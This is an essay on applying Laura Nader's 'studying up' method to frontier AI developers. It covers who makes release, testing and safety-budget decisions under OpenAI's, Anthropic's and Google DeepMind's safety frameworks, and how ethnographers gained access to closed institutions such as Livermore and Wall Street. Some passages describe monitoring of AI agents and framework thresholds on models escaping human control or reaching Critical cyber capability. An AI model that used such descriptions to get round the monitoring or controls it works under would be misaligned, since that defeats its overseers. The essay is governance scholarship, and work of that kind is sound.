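# Studying Up Frontier AI Developers: What Nader's Method Can Show About Safety Decisions

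## Nader's method and the safety decisions it would be applied to

Studying up is research on powerful people and institutions and how they use their power. The name comes from the American anthropologist Laura Nader, who published the essay *Up the Anthropologist* in the 1972 collection *Reinventing Anthropology*. In it, she asked her colleagues why they wrote so much about colonised peoples, peasants and the urban poor, and so little about the banks, law firms, corporations and government agencies whose decisions shaped those people's lives.

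Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They fit Nader's idea of a neglected subject well. A few executives and committees at each company decide when to release a new model to the public, how hard to test it for dangerous abilities beforehand, and how much staff time and computing power to devote to safety. Many people who have no part in these decisions live with the results. Most of what outsiders know about the decisions comes from documents the companies publish about themselves. Whether Nader's method could show more depends a good deal on how she expected a researcher to gain access.

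### Nader's reasons for studying up

Nader gave three reasons for studying up, and the first was its effect on students. In *Contrarian Anthropology* (2018), a collection of her essays, she recalls the Berkeley of the 1960s, where the Free Speech Movement ran alongside the civil rights, feminist, consumer and anti-war movements. Many students were indignant about how American institutions worked but found little use for that indignation in anthropology. Nader thought it was useful, because someone who suspects that an agency is failing the public will ask questions that a more detached observer would not think of.

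Her second reason was scientific adequacy, because anthropologists could not get their theories right from a lopsided sample. If researchers only ask why some people are poor, they will tend to look for the answer among the poor. Nader wanted them to ask instead why other people are so rich. She also wanted them to ask why car manufacturers resist change, a question usually asked about peasants. Slums were another of her examples. A fieldworker who stays in the neighbourhood sees its residents, while one who begins with the people in authority sees banks and insurers that refuse to do business there, and landlords and officials who let the building code go unenforced. Nader also raised the possibility that fieldwork as anthropologists knew it depended on the researcher being the more powerful party, and that this had influenced their theories.

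Nader wanted researchers to study the powerful as well as the powerless, following a problem up, down or sideways as it required. She described this as a vertical slice, in which the researcher follows one problem through all levels of a social hierarchy. In her example, a researcher who attributes a pattern among poor families to poverty has not tested the claim until someone has looked for the same pattern among middle-class and rich families. A slice can also follow a chain of decisions. For a single AI model, it might include the contract workers who rate its answers, the engineers who test it, the managers who set their deadlines, the chief executive and the board, and the people who use the model or whose work it changes.

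The third reason was democratic relevance. Nader wrote that never before had so few people held the power of life and death over so many. Citizens are supposed to be able to influence the institutions that govern their lives, but she thought most Americans did not know enough to try. They did not know who made a decision, what rules applied, or where a complaint went. Anthropologists were used to describing unfamiliar societies from scratch, so she proposed that they describe their own country's bureaucracies for the benefit of the people subject to them.

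This third reason sets the hardest standard for research on AI companies, because a study can help citizens or legislators with a decision about a particular model only if it names the company and appears while the decision still matters. A study meant to correct an academic theory could use evidence that is ten years old and carefully anonymised.

### What her students found

Much of the essay's evidence came from Berkeley students who had studied institutions in California. One project was about the state's insurance department, which regulates insurers and takes complaints from policyholders. Another was about the Better Business Bureau in Oakland, a private body that businesses fund and that takes consumers' complaints about businesses. Students also studied the agency responsible for controlling air pollution in the Bay Area, and how corporations use the courts.

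These projects are largely about who has access to whom. Regulated industries were in regular, often informal contact with agency officials, and the two sides treated each other as fellow professionals. Members of the public approached the agencies as complainants, through formal channels, and learned little about how officials reached their decisions. The students who studied corporations and the courts ran into a different problem. They described companies so secretive that they would withhold information even from researchers with no stake in the matter.

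Nader offered these student papers, most of them about a single office, as examples of what anthropologists could do. They cannot support a general claim about American regulation. They are more useful as evidence about method, because their results were uneven, a point Nader did not dwell on. Students got far enough into public agencies to describe how officials treated industry and the public. Those who tried to study private corporations, which is what AI developers are, could mainly describe being kept out.

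### Four obstacles

Nader expected objections and sorted them under access, attitudes, ethics and methodology.

The usual objection to studying powerful people was that access is difficult. Critics said that the powerful do not want to be studied, are busy and scattered over many places, and can be risky to cross. Nader answered that anthropologists had met all of these problems elsewhere. They had worked among openly hostile people, and the profession called overcoming that hostility "making rapport". She found it odd that the same researchers were so timid at home. In her view, access to the powerful was no harder than access anywhere else, or at least nobody had properly tested whether it was.

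The last point is fair, but nobody had tested Nader's view either. Anthropologists have since tried to, in places such as weapons laboratories and investment banks. Her view is also in tension with her second reason. If earlier fieldwork depended on the researcher being the stronger party, its successes are weak evidence of what rapport can do when the researcher is the weaker one. Hostile villagers could make a researcher's life miserable, but they usually lacked the legal departments, locked buildings and confidentiality agreements that companies can use to keep researchers out.

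On attitudes, Nader discussed anthropologists' own preferences. They had gone abroad to document human variety, they sympathised with underdogs, and many believed that a detached scientist should leave reform to others. She replied that choosing a subject always involves values, even if the findings are free of them.

Taste was not the only obstacle. Universities can also block a study of the powerful before its subjects need to, as an episode that Nader described more fully in *Contrarian Anthropology* shows. Before the essay appeared, two Berkeley graduate students had joined two Harvard law students to study a powerful Washington law firm, which Nader later named as Covington & Burling. The plan caused an uproar among the Berkeley faculty. Several of her colleagues felt that power was not a proper subject, and the students lost their funding despite her protest. Years later, when she was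 writing about energy experts, her department chair advised her to "get off this energy kick" because it would not earn her a promotion.

Nader thought the discussion of ethics was confused. Colleagues who worried about deceiving or embarrassing an American institution had often worried less about doing the same to villagers in other countries. She asked whether one ethic applied to studying up and another to studying down. Her answer relied on a distinction between a person's private life and public role. An official's family deserves the same protection as anyone else's, but the public has a legitimate interest in how the official makes decisions. The distinction applies reasonably well to AI executives, although their role, which affects the public, is legally private.

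The methodological obstacle was participant observation, fieldwork in which the researcher spends long periods among the people studied and takes part in their life. Anthropologists regarded it as the defining method of their field, but it is hard to do in a place that refuses the researcher entry. Nader's example was a Washington law firm that did so, which many anthropologists would therefore have ruled out as a subject. Nader argued that they should care less about participant observation, which had acquired a certain mystique, and more about the question they wanted to answer.

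Nader listed several alternatives to participant observation. Researchers could interview people formally and informally. They could read an institution's public relations documents to see how it wanted to appear, and its internal documents, where they could get them, to see how it worked. Memoirs could substitute for experience that would take an outsider years to acquire. Finally, in what she called "self-analysis", researchers should note how the institution receives them, whom it sends them to, what it withholds and how it describes them, because its treatment of an outsider is also evidence. The students who could report little about corporations except their secrecy had already done some of this unintentionally.

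When an AI company refuses a researcher's request, self-analysis shows that the company is protecting something but not what it is. A company hiding a scandal may send the same polite refusal as one protecting a trade secret.

### What the method assumes

Of the five conditions for all this, Nader stated some openly and only implied the others in how she expected the work to go.

1. Access can be won through rapport. A closed door is where fieldwork normally starts, and patience, tact and time will open it. This supposes that the people a researcher befriends have the authority to let the researcher in, which a company's engineers may not.

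2. The law opens public institutions. Nader argued that social scientists should be able to enter government agencies because laws protect the public's access to information in the public interest. The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies and not private companies, so with an AI developer it can at most reach what the company has sent to the government.

3. Informants can speak. An interview needs candour, meaning an informant's willingness and freedom to say what they know, including what harms the institution. Nader's later work gives this some support. After she criticised the mindset of energy scientists, dozens of them wrote to her, among them laboratory heads and Nobel laureates, about overspecialisation, bureaucracy and self-censorship at work. They were senior people, though, and self-censorship was one of the things they were reporting.

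4. Documents can be had. Public relations material is always available. Internal documents are the valuable ones, and Nader did not have much to offer on how to obtain them from an institution that keeps them to itself.

5. The researcher stands outside. In Nader's picture the anthropologist belongs to a university and owes nothing to the institution under study. Someone who needs a company's permission to test its models, or its money, or perhaps a job there in two years, is in a different position.

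### The three decisions

Three kinds of safety decision are small enough to observe, unlike the whole subject of how AI companies handle safety. People inside each company have to make all three, in some form, for every major model.

A release decision settles whether, when and with what safeguards to make a model available. It usually involves several choices, because a company can give a model to its own staff first, then to selected customers, then to everyone, and can add filters or monitoring at each step. Decisions about internal use count too, since a model can do damage inside the company that built it.

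Developers testing a model must decide which dangers to look for, how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, who does the work and what result should count as a warning. These choices are easy to overlook because the public sees only the scores, usually in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. A model can get the same score because it is harmless or because the testers made too little effort to draw out its abilities.

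The safety budget is the share of people, computing power, money and time that a company gives to safety. It is the least visible of the three, though figures occasionally become public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models has a compute overhead of about 20 per cent. That figure covers one safeguard at one company and does not show what share of OpenAI's computing power goes to safety as a whole.

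The three depend on each other. A fixed release date limits the time for testing, and the budget limits how many people can test. A study that covers only the release decision may therefore miss the important choice, which someone made months earlier when drawing up a schedule.

### Who decides, on paper

Each of the three companies publishes a safety framework, a policy on which risks it tests for, what safeguards they trigger and who decides.

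The frameworks are most specific about release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test each new frontier model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold in one of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that accelerates AI research. A model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. Staff describe the safeguards in a second report, and the group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others.

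All of this is advice, and the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept any remaining risk. That same person appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and can decide without the group; OpenAI notes that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information.

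These rules date from April 2025 and may not last. In August 2026 Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but on 1 September the company was still classifying a new model under it, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, adds some legal responsibilities, such as oversight by the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for EU purposes. It refers readers to the appendix of the 2025 document for detail on how OpenAI decides on deployment.

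Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, centres on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two people make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. Afterwards they share the decision, the report and the internal criticism with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors.

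The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. An extra check makes sense here because that argument is always tempting in a competitive industry. But the requirement applies only if someone judges that marginal risk plays a "major role" in the case, and the people who prepare the case have a lot of influence over how it looks.

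Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, a model that has reached one of the company's capability thresholds goes to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not identify who performs this function. High-risk uses inside the company need the same approval when the danger concerns AI research or a model escaping human control. The section on governance is a single paragraph that describes responsibilities as clearly defined and allocated but does not set out the allocation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the section thin. In its yearly report on responsible AI, Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's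 board. Who sits on the forum and how it settles disagreements would be among the first things for a fieldworker to find out.

The frameworks assign responsibility for testing but leave its content largely to judgment. OpenAI's advisory group decides whether a doubtful case falls under the framework, and whether automated tests suffice or a model needs a "deep dive" with human experts. Outside evaluators take part if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and they are available. Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model before its first external release, but the company's governance function can waive the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers.

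Anthropic used to define safety levels in advance, with a list of controls for each. It now asks for a convincing argument that risk is low, because it found the lists too rigid. It requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only when a covered model has passed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version leaves out too much for a reader to assess it properly. The Trust can also request a review, and it approves the choice of reviewers. Anthropic (2026) dates both powers to April 2026 in its history of the policy.

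The three companies' rules contain very little about the budget. OpenAI makes the chief executive or the designated person responsible for "resourcing" the framework, and the advisory group can recommend longer-term investments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the "allocation of sufficient resources". Google DeepMind's paragraph on governance does not mention resources. None of the companies gives an amount, a minimum share or a test of what would be sufficient, so an outsider could not tell whether one had broken its own rule on spending.

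### Procedure and use

Nader would have classed a safety framework as public relations, though it is more informative than most such documents. It shows who is supposed to receive reports, in what order, and who signs off at the end. It cannot show how often the chief executive overrules the advisers, whether the advisers soften recommendations they expect to be rejected, or whether the launch date was settled before the tests began. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines twelve frameworks from before the 2026 rewrites and finds that most companies kept wide discretion over important steps and left it unclear who had the final say or a veto.

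Even whether an office exists can be unclear. OpenAI's compliance document of May 2026 lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. In August, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The document doesn't settle the dispute, and both accounts may be partly true if the people moved but the function stayed.

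The companies also write the rules that bind them and can change those rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped the pledge, partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were moving ahead quickly. Anthropic explains the change in the new text and still promises to delay in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its rivals. Version 3.4 was the fifth version to take effect in 2026, so a researcher checking whether Anthropic followed its policy must first establish which version was in force at the time.

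Sometimes a company reports its own lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The second lapse is more serious, because a weak test can miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. These disclosures are evidence about practice, but the company chose what to examine and publish. The policy now also provides for a yearly outside review, which checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but not whether the resulting decisions were good.

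OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026 shows how much can remain unsettled even when a company announces that it is applying its framework. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI halts further development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote there that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It tightened security, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and paused the internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. Other work on the model evidently continued. The evidence was still "preliminary" when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in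 an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model.

One can read this as the framework working, since the company noticed a warning sign, published it the next day and restricted work on the model before it was sure. One can also read it as a partial pause where the written rule called for a full one. Which reading is right depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold, and on whether the new controls met the Critical standard that the rule requires. Somebody at OpenAI answered both questions that August. In the framework, OpenAI commits to documenting the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and its employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, but outsiders see only what the company decides to publish.

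## Fieldwork in closed institutions: access and the researcher's position

Since Nader's essay, anthropologists have tried to study weapons scientists, bankers, film people and investors. *Power in Plain Sight* (2011), a post on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, argued that studying up had never been as rare or as hard as the profession believed. That seems about half right, because researchers who persisted usually found people willing to talk, but few got to watch those people make a decision.

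### Living next to the laboratory

Hugh Gusterson's study of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California is probably the closest precedent for fieldwork on a secretive technical organisation. Livermore is one of two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and Gusterson was an unlikely visitor because he had been an activist for the nuclear freeze, a campaign to halt the arms race. *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002), a New York Times interview, recounts how the campaign sent him to debate a Livermore weapons designer at a high school, and how he was shocked to find that he liked the man. As a graduate student at Stanford, he dropped a plan to work in Africa, and in 1987 he moved to the town of Livermore.

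Gusterson spent two and a half years doing his research next door to the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a review of the resulting book in MIT Technology Review, incorrectly places him "at the Lawrence Livermore Labs". National security law barred him from observing any of the laboratory's roughly 8,000 employees at work. In a public talk, *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, he said the cafeteria was the only part of the site he could enter.

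Gusterson's first contact was a weapons designer, the father of a student he knew. Gusterson drove over one evening to ask whether the project was feasible. The man asked whether he had brought a notebook, then talked for three hours about his life. The next day he phoned with the names and numbers of five colleagues, who passed Gusterson on to others, and soon dozens of scientists had agreed to talk.

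Gusterson called the rest of his fieldwork "deep hanging out". He lived in three houses with people who worked at the laboratory. He went to church on Sundays and got to know the ministers, whose congregations were full of weapons scientists. He spent a lot of time in bars, went to a singles group, joined hiking groups, and played baseball and basketball in the laboratory's sports league. He told Dreifus that he always identified himself and explained what he was doing.

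In a 1997 article, *Studying Up Revisited*, Gusterson named this approach polymorphous engagement. Monahan and Fisher, in *Strategies for Obtaining Access to Secretive or Guarded Organizations*, quote his definition, in which the researcher meets informants at dispersed sites while "collecting data eclectically from a disparate array of sources in many different ways". Gusterson's other sources included activists' accounts, press coverage and specialist journals. The idea is close to Nader's advice, though Gusterson did more participant observation than the definition suggests. He shared homes and spent Sundays with these people for years, but did not see them at work.

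He could do that because Livermore was a small town where the laboratory's staff lived, worshipped and drank near each other. The method depends on some community outside the workplace. Where employees live scattered across a large city, a researcher has to find or wait for occasions that bring them together.

### Beliefs and decisions

More of the scientists Gusterson met were liberals than conservatives, although he had expected right-wing Republicans. Some had marched against the Vietnam War, and about 70 per cent were active Christians. The scientists had taken the job more for the equipment, teamwork and relaxed atmosphere than out of hostility to communism. Several thought it more ethical to work on nuclear weapons than on conventional ones, because they believed nuclear weapons were meant never to be used, whereas armies use napalm and land mines on people.

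When Gusterson asked the laboratory's scientists whether they thought about the ethics of their work, they kept telling him that they did but their colleagues didn't. He concluded that the scientists did think about it, but that the laboratory gave them no place to do so together. In a passage from his book reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, a laboratory administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement gives the impression that most employees had never thought much about morality and had simply needed a well-paid job. If Gusterson is right, the administrator was wrong about his colleagues, and so was nearly everyone who stayed. But the scientists may also have said they thought about ethics because an anthropologist was asking. Either way, one insider's account of what colleagues believe is weak evidence when they don't discuss the subject with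 each other.

Secrecy limited the conversations less than one might expect. Rules kept the scientists from discussing their work even with their spouses, and one wife learned what her husband's project was only by sitting in on his interview for the book. But in *Working with Secrets*, an extract from that book, Gusterson (1996) noted that the laboratory applied its rules unevenly and that individual scientists interpreted them in very different ways. Scientists could still talk about what a test felt like, even if they could not describe a warhead.

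The tests turned out to be central to the laboratory, and an elite designer might spend 18 months preparing for one. Besides giving technical results, a test showed which designers had good judgment, trained the younger ones, and persuaded everyone involved that they controlled the weapon. Gusterson could therefore explain why a test ban threatened the laboratory as a community, which the official argument about ageing warheads did not cover. MIT News' 1996 article *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports him saying that the test ban debate had split Livermore by generation, with older scientists believing that only explosions were adequate and younger ones having more faith in simulation.

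Gusterson also studied a particular decision, the end of American nuclear testing, which required a different approach from his work on beliefs. His account is in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. In 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium that still allowed up to fifteen more tests. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, worried that those tests would lead back to permanent testing. In May 1993 she called a two-day meeting in Washington and invited the directors of the weapons laboratories to make their case. To their consternation, she also invited three physicists who favoured a ban, including Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer.

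Gusterson interviewed ten people who had attended the meeting, including O'Leary. Their accounts differed, but all ten agreed that it had gone badly for the directors. On the second afternoon, one director said the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without testing if they received the same resources as before. The programme that followed began at $4.5 billion a year and later grew to more than $8 billion.

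All of that came from interviews with participants on several sides of an argument, some of whom had no obligations to the laboratory directors, rather than from church or the basketball team. In that respect, the work is more like Diane Vaughan's archival study of the Challenger launch than his years in Livermore. But those years did help him judge the decision's importance. He had known the laboratory when its managers called testing indispensable, so he could see how strange it was that, within a decade, they had built a staff consensus around the opposite view.

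The conditions also favoured the researcher in ways that a private company can prevent. A cabinet secretary had called the meeting and invited outsiders, and she was later willing to talk about it. Weapons research was publicly funded, so Gusterson could compare spending before and after the Cold War and show that it had risen.

### Wall Street, Hollywood and private equity

*How to Study People Who Do Not Want to be Studied* (Souleles, 2018) describes how Karen Ho gained access to Wall Street by taking a job at an investment bank as an internal consultant. She went through the training and absorbed the outlook that came with it. Afterwards she used former colleagues and fellow Princeton alumni as a network of informants. Her book *Liquidated* (2009) draws on this work to describe how bankers learn to think. In her view, a short-term ethos, in which everything should be easy to sell or abandon,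 runs through all of Wall Street.

Daniel Souleles, who studied a different part of finance, disputes the last step. Private equity firms buy whole companies, mostly with other people's money and loans, run them for three to ten years and then try to sell them at a profit. They cannot get out of an investment quickly, whereas investment bankers advise on a sale and move on. Souleles argues that if most of a researcher's informants are bankers, finance will start to look the way bankers describe it. The objection seems right, but it doesn't undermine Ho's findings about the bankers themselves. She had deep access to one kind of firm, and the problem arose when she generalised from it to another.

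When Sherry Ortner studied Hollywood, its offices and boardrooms were closed to her, so she turned to what she called interface ethnography, which means going to the events where a closed group presents itself to the public. At entertainment-industry conferences she met established professionals and people still trying to break in, a wider mix than she would have reached if each informant had referred her to a friend. People at such events are performing, which is a weakness of the method, but Monahan and Fisher, who cite her work, count it as an advantage because speakers are acting out their professional identities and telling the stories their peers expect. Interface ethnography is therefore good for learning how an industry talks about itself and for meeting people to interview later, though a panel discussion would be poor evidence of why a studio approved a particular film.

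Souleles set out in 2012 to learn why private equity investors buy, manage and sell companies as they do. Hoping to observe work in one firm's office, he called or emailed a hundred firms. None agreed, and most never answered. Two showed interest for a while. At one, a mid-level executive who had once been a journalist asked for a written explanation of the project. Souleles sent a long, careful one that offered presentations and reports in return for access. She replied that it sounded interesting "but we are going to pass".

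Souleles finally gained access through conferences. He had heard a lecture by Gillian Tett, a Financial Times journalist trained in anthropology, who compared finance conferences to the Tajik marriage rituals she had once studied, because both bring a scattered group together and let it restate who belongs and how the world works. He then saw a LinkedIn advertisement for a one-day event costing about $400, said he couldn't afford it, and got in for about half. He collected twelve business cards there, and five of those people agreed to talk. Their referrals and a second event brought the total to fourteen informants. Over two years he interviewed 83 people, some more than once, and attended sixteen conferences and events.

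Arranging an interview could take months, even with a friendly contact. One venture capital partner's assistant began looking for a date in January 2014 and was still apologising for the delay in mid-May. The interview turned out to be one of the researcher's best.

At the conferences, Souleles met investors, the people who supply their money, compliance staff and consultants, and could see how their jobs fit together in a deal. He admits that without time in an office he could not learn its rhythms, and that he doesn't know what he missed. But he doubts that an office would have been enough. A private equity deal might happen on an analyst's spreadsheet, in a strategy session in Manhattan, on a site visit to Dubuque, Iowa, or in a hotel where the parties negotiate the sale, and it depends on pension law that lets institutions invest. A researcher at any one of these places would see only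 part of the deal, and a researcher who studies an AI company's release decision from one place may have the same problem.

### Nine ways in

Torin Monahan and Jill Fisher have done fieldwork in hospitals, in companies that run drug trials, and in "fusion centers", where American security agencies pool intelligence. Their list of nine strategies for gaining access to guarded organisations is the most practical guide in this literature.

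Six of the nine strategies are about getting a conversation or a visit. Researchers can go to industry and government conferences, where the people staffing the booths can't leave and often know whom to call. They can find names and make cold calls; Fisher got past one large company's switchboard only after she saw a photograph of its vice presidents in an advertisement. They should communicate legitimacy by mentioning their university and funder, and they should seem less of a threat, which depends partly on the words they use. Clinical trial companies will happily discuss how they obtain patients' consent but are alarmed by the word "ethics", and surveillance officials react the same way to "privacy". When a site keeps putting them off, Monahan and Fisher arrange a trip to its city, mention that they will be in town, call several times a day once there, and if necessary say what time they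 will arrive. Finally, they pursue several organisations at once so that one refusal does not end the project.

The last of these assumes that there are several organisations to choose from. A researcher can usually study one hospital in place of another, but a researcher who wants to know how a particular AI company decided to release a particular model has no substitute site.

The other three strategies do not require entry. One is to file freedom of information requests, which can take years and may yield heavily redacted pages. Another is to combine what is already online, such as leaked documents, financial filings, budgets and files an organisation has left on its own website. The third, indirect access, is to interview outsiders who have been inside, such as contractors, inspectors and vendors. Talking to vendors gave Monahan and Fisher information on about twice as many hospitals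 as they had entered.

Fisher also used indirect access to learn about clinics she could not visit. She had asked to visit clinics that test new drugs on healthy volunteers, and some had refused. Volunteers moved between clinics, so she could ask them about the ones she had not seen. They generally complained most about the clinics that had turned her away, which gave her a likely reason for the refusals. This result also suggests that a study based only on institutions that agree to take part may show the better-run ones. It comes from a single research project, and Monahan and Fisher do not give figures for it.

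Monahan and Fisher warn about covert research, where someone takes a job or volunteers in order to study an organisation secretly. This makes informed consent impossible, and although they allow that it may occasionally be necessary, they doubt that it can ever be fully ethical. It is also likely to backfire with powerful subjects, who will probably find out and can then sue, or complain to the researcher's university and funders. Covert research also makes the organisation warier of the next researcher who asks for access.

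Organisations increasingly expect favours in return for access, and researchers have worked as interns, written reports and grant proposals, given lectures and analysed data. Monahan and Fisher warn that such favours can create confusion over what counts as research, lead to disputes over who owns the results, and encourage self-censorship. The organisation may also take over the project, or exploit a junior scholar who badly needs it to succeed. Monahan and Fisher have signed companies' standard non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), but only when the legal team also signed a memorandum written for the study. Neither has ever let an organisation review a manuscript. They advise researchers who do agree to a review to set a deadline and limit the organisation to requesting corrections of fact.

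The nine strategies all worked for Monahan and Fisher or their colleagues, but the paper does not report how often each failed. They write that the harder a visit was to arrange, the less the researcher could expect to see.

### Sympathy, dependence and informants who answer back

Reflexivity means examining how the researcher's own position, sympathies and dependence shape the findings. Gusterson has described how fieldwork changed him. He arrived afraid of the bomb and had bad dreams about nuclear war. Over time he absorbed the scientists' ease with their work, and the dreams stopped. He compared himself to a monogamous anthropologist who, after years among polygamists, no longer finds it odd to see a man with four wives. He thinks someone the culture has not changed "[hasn't] done the fieldwork properly".

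The reviewer for MIT Technology Review, who had written a book about nuclear weapons work and opposed it, thought Gusterson's liking for the designers strengthened the book, because he could not have understood them so well without it. But the reviewer complained that he had gone from respecting the scientists' stories to withholding judgment on whether they were right. MIT News reported that Gusterson now viewed weapons work as "important and honorable", but in the sentence it quotes from the book, those words describe what the designer in the school debate believed. In his later public talk, Gusterson showed a picture of a missile and asked the audience whether they shared the scientists' faith that it would never leave its silo, so he had not simply adopted the scientists' views. He lost his fear more than his doubts. That could still affect a study, since Nader had valued indignation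 in a researcher and Gusterson was more comfortable by the end than when he began.

He also studied the anti-nuclear protesters, which was a partial safeguard. According to the University of California Press, which published *Nuclear Rites*, he found the two groups alike in surprising ways.

A researcher may also start out too close to the subjects. *'I could be one of them'* (2023), a paper about fieldwork among experts on elections and democracy, argues that people who study experts lack the outsider's view that fieldworkers used to have. These researchers share their informants' vocabulary and assumptions, so they may fail to notice what needs explaining.

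Researchers depend on gatekeepers, who shape a study from the first introduction. Melissa Fisher's research on women on Wall Street took off after two well-connected women met her for breakfast and listed about twenty people, nearly all of whom agreed to take part. Souleles admits to some envy of such stories but warns that whoever provides access also biases the research that follows. Gusterson's first informant was a refugee from North Korea who had gone into weapons work to fight communism. Most of the people Gusterson met later had other motives, which suggests that church, sport and shared housing took him well beyond that man's circle.

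Gatekeepers can also withdraw access. According to an E-International Relations article on fieldwork among security professionals, interviews in that field are so rare that one refusal can end a project. Monahan and Fisher report that potential informants often look up a researcher's publications before replying, to see whether the researcher's politics suit them. Researchers who hope to return therefore have a reason to write gently about the institution, even if nobody there asks them to.

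Informants also form their own theories about the researcher. Souleles was a white man in his late twenties, in a suit, from Columbia University, and the financiers he met joked that he was really after a job. He thinks this made them friendlier, but that some may have treated the interview as career advice and held back as a result. When Gusterson gave a talk about his research at Livermore, one H-bomb designer came in a loincloth, carrying a goat's head with a rattle inside, and shook it each time Gusterson made a point. Gusterson took it as satire on anthropologists and their "primitives", and he called the man one of his favourites. Some objections will be less friendly when the informant's employer has lawyers.

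### What a researcher owes the powerful

Gusterson told Dreifus that people have a right not to be studied if they don't want to be. The methods that get researchers into closed institutions are hard to reconcile with that principle. Monahan and Fisher insist that participation must be voluntary, and they describe the barely announced visit as a way to help a busy organisation make time for an outsider. That description is generous, since the method involves phoning several times a day. Souleles began by contacting firms as their websites asked, because ethnographers like to respect the rules of the people they study. He came to see that the secretaries and general email addresses were there to turn people like him away, so a researcher who respected the firms' rules would have no study.

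Whether a refusal should stop the research depends largely on who refuses. An individual can decline an interview, and no researcher in this literature proposes to ignore that. It is less clear that a company can forbid outsiders to ask its former staff, vendors and critics about its conduct. Nader's distinction between private life and public role supports treating the two refusals differently, since it protects the person without giving the institution a veto over the research.

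Some anthropologists think the profession's ethics need revising for research on powerful subjects. Elise Edwards, who has written about her dealings with a very prominent informant, observes that most ethical discussion assumes the anthropologist has more power than the informant, and asks what happens when the informant has more. Monahan and Fisher add that collaborative research, which aims to empower the people it studies, would be wrong with a group that was violating civil liberties, because it could help the group violate them more efficiently.

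However, the imbalance can reverse when the researcher starts to write, because someone who waited five months for an appointment may then shape how readers see the person they met. In the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *More than Native*, an ethnographer who studied a businessman-politician describes feeling uneasy about the power to portray him in ways that could endanger his activities.

Gusterson's own second thoughts are the strongest argument for caution. In the mid-1990s, after his success at Livermore, he went to Russia to interview a few nuclear weapons scientists. Gusterson (2025), in *I was wrong when I studied Russian nuclear weapons scientists*, admits to two mistakes. He had thought of the scientists as a kind of weapons designer and paid too little attention to their being Russian. More seriously, he had not worked out beforehand the risks of the interviews to himself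 or to them, in a country where surveillance and arbitrary detention were greater dangers than in the United States. He attributes this partly to anthropologists' habit of worrying about vulnerable people at the bottom of a society and not about its elites.

The Russian scientists were important in their laboratories, but their own government could still have arrested them. Nader's distinction would not have protected them, because the dangerous subject was their official work, not their private lives. Many employees of powerful organisations are in a milder version of this position. They are well paid and have some influence over matters of public concern, but their employer can punish them for discussing those matters. A researcher's obligations to these employees depend more on who has power over them than on how much influence they have.

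Researchers usually protect their sources with confidentiality, but this works badly when they study particular decisions. Gusterson could name O'Leary as one of his ten witnesses to the 1993 meeting because she had been a cabinet secretary and could speak for herself. If only ten people attended a company's meeting about a release, the chief executive might work out who had talked even from an account without names.

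## Fieldwork at AI companies and in the communities around them

Nader's phrase entered AI research through work on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated systems treat different groups justly. In *Studying Up*, Barabas, Doyle and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers in this field relied too heavily on computational and legal analysis and did not examine the assumptions behind their data. They proposed directing research questions at the people with authority over a system.

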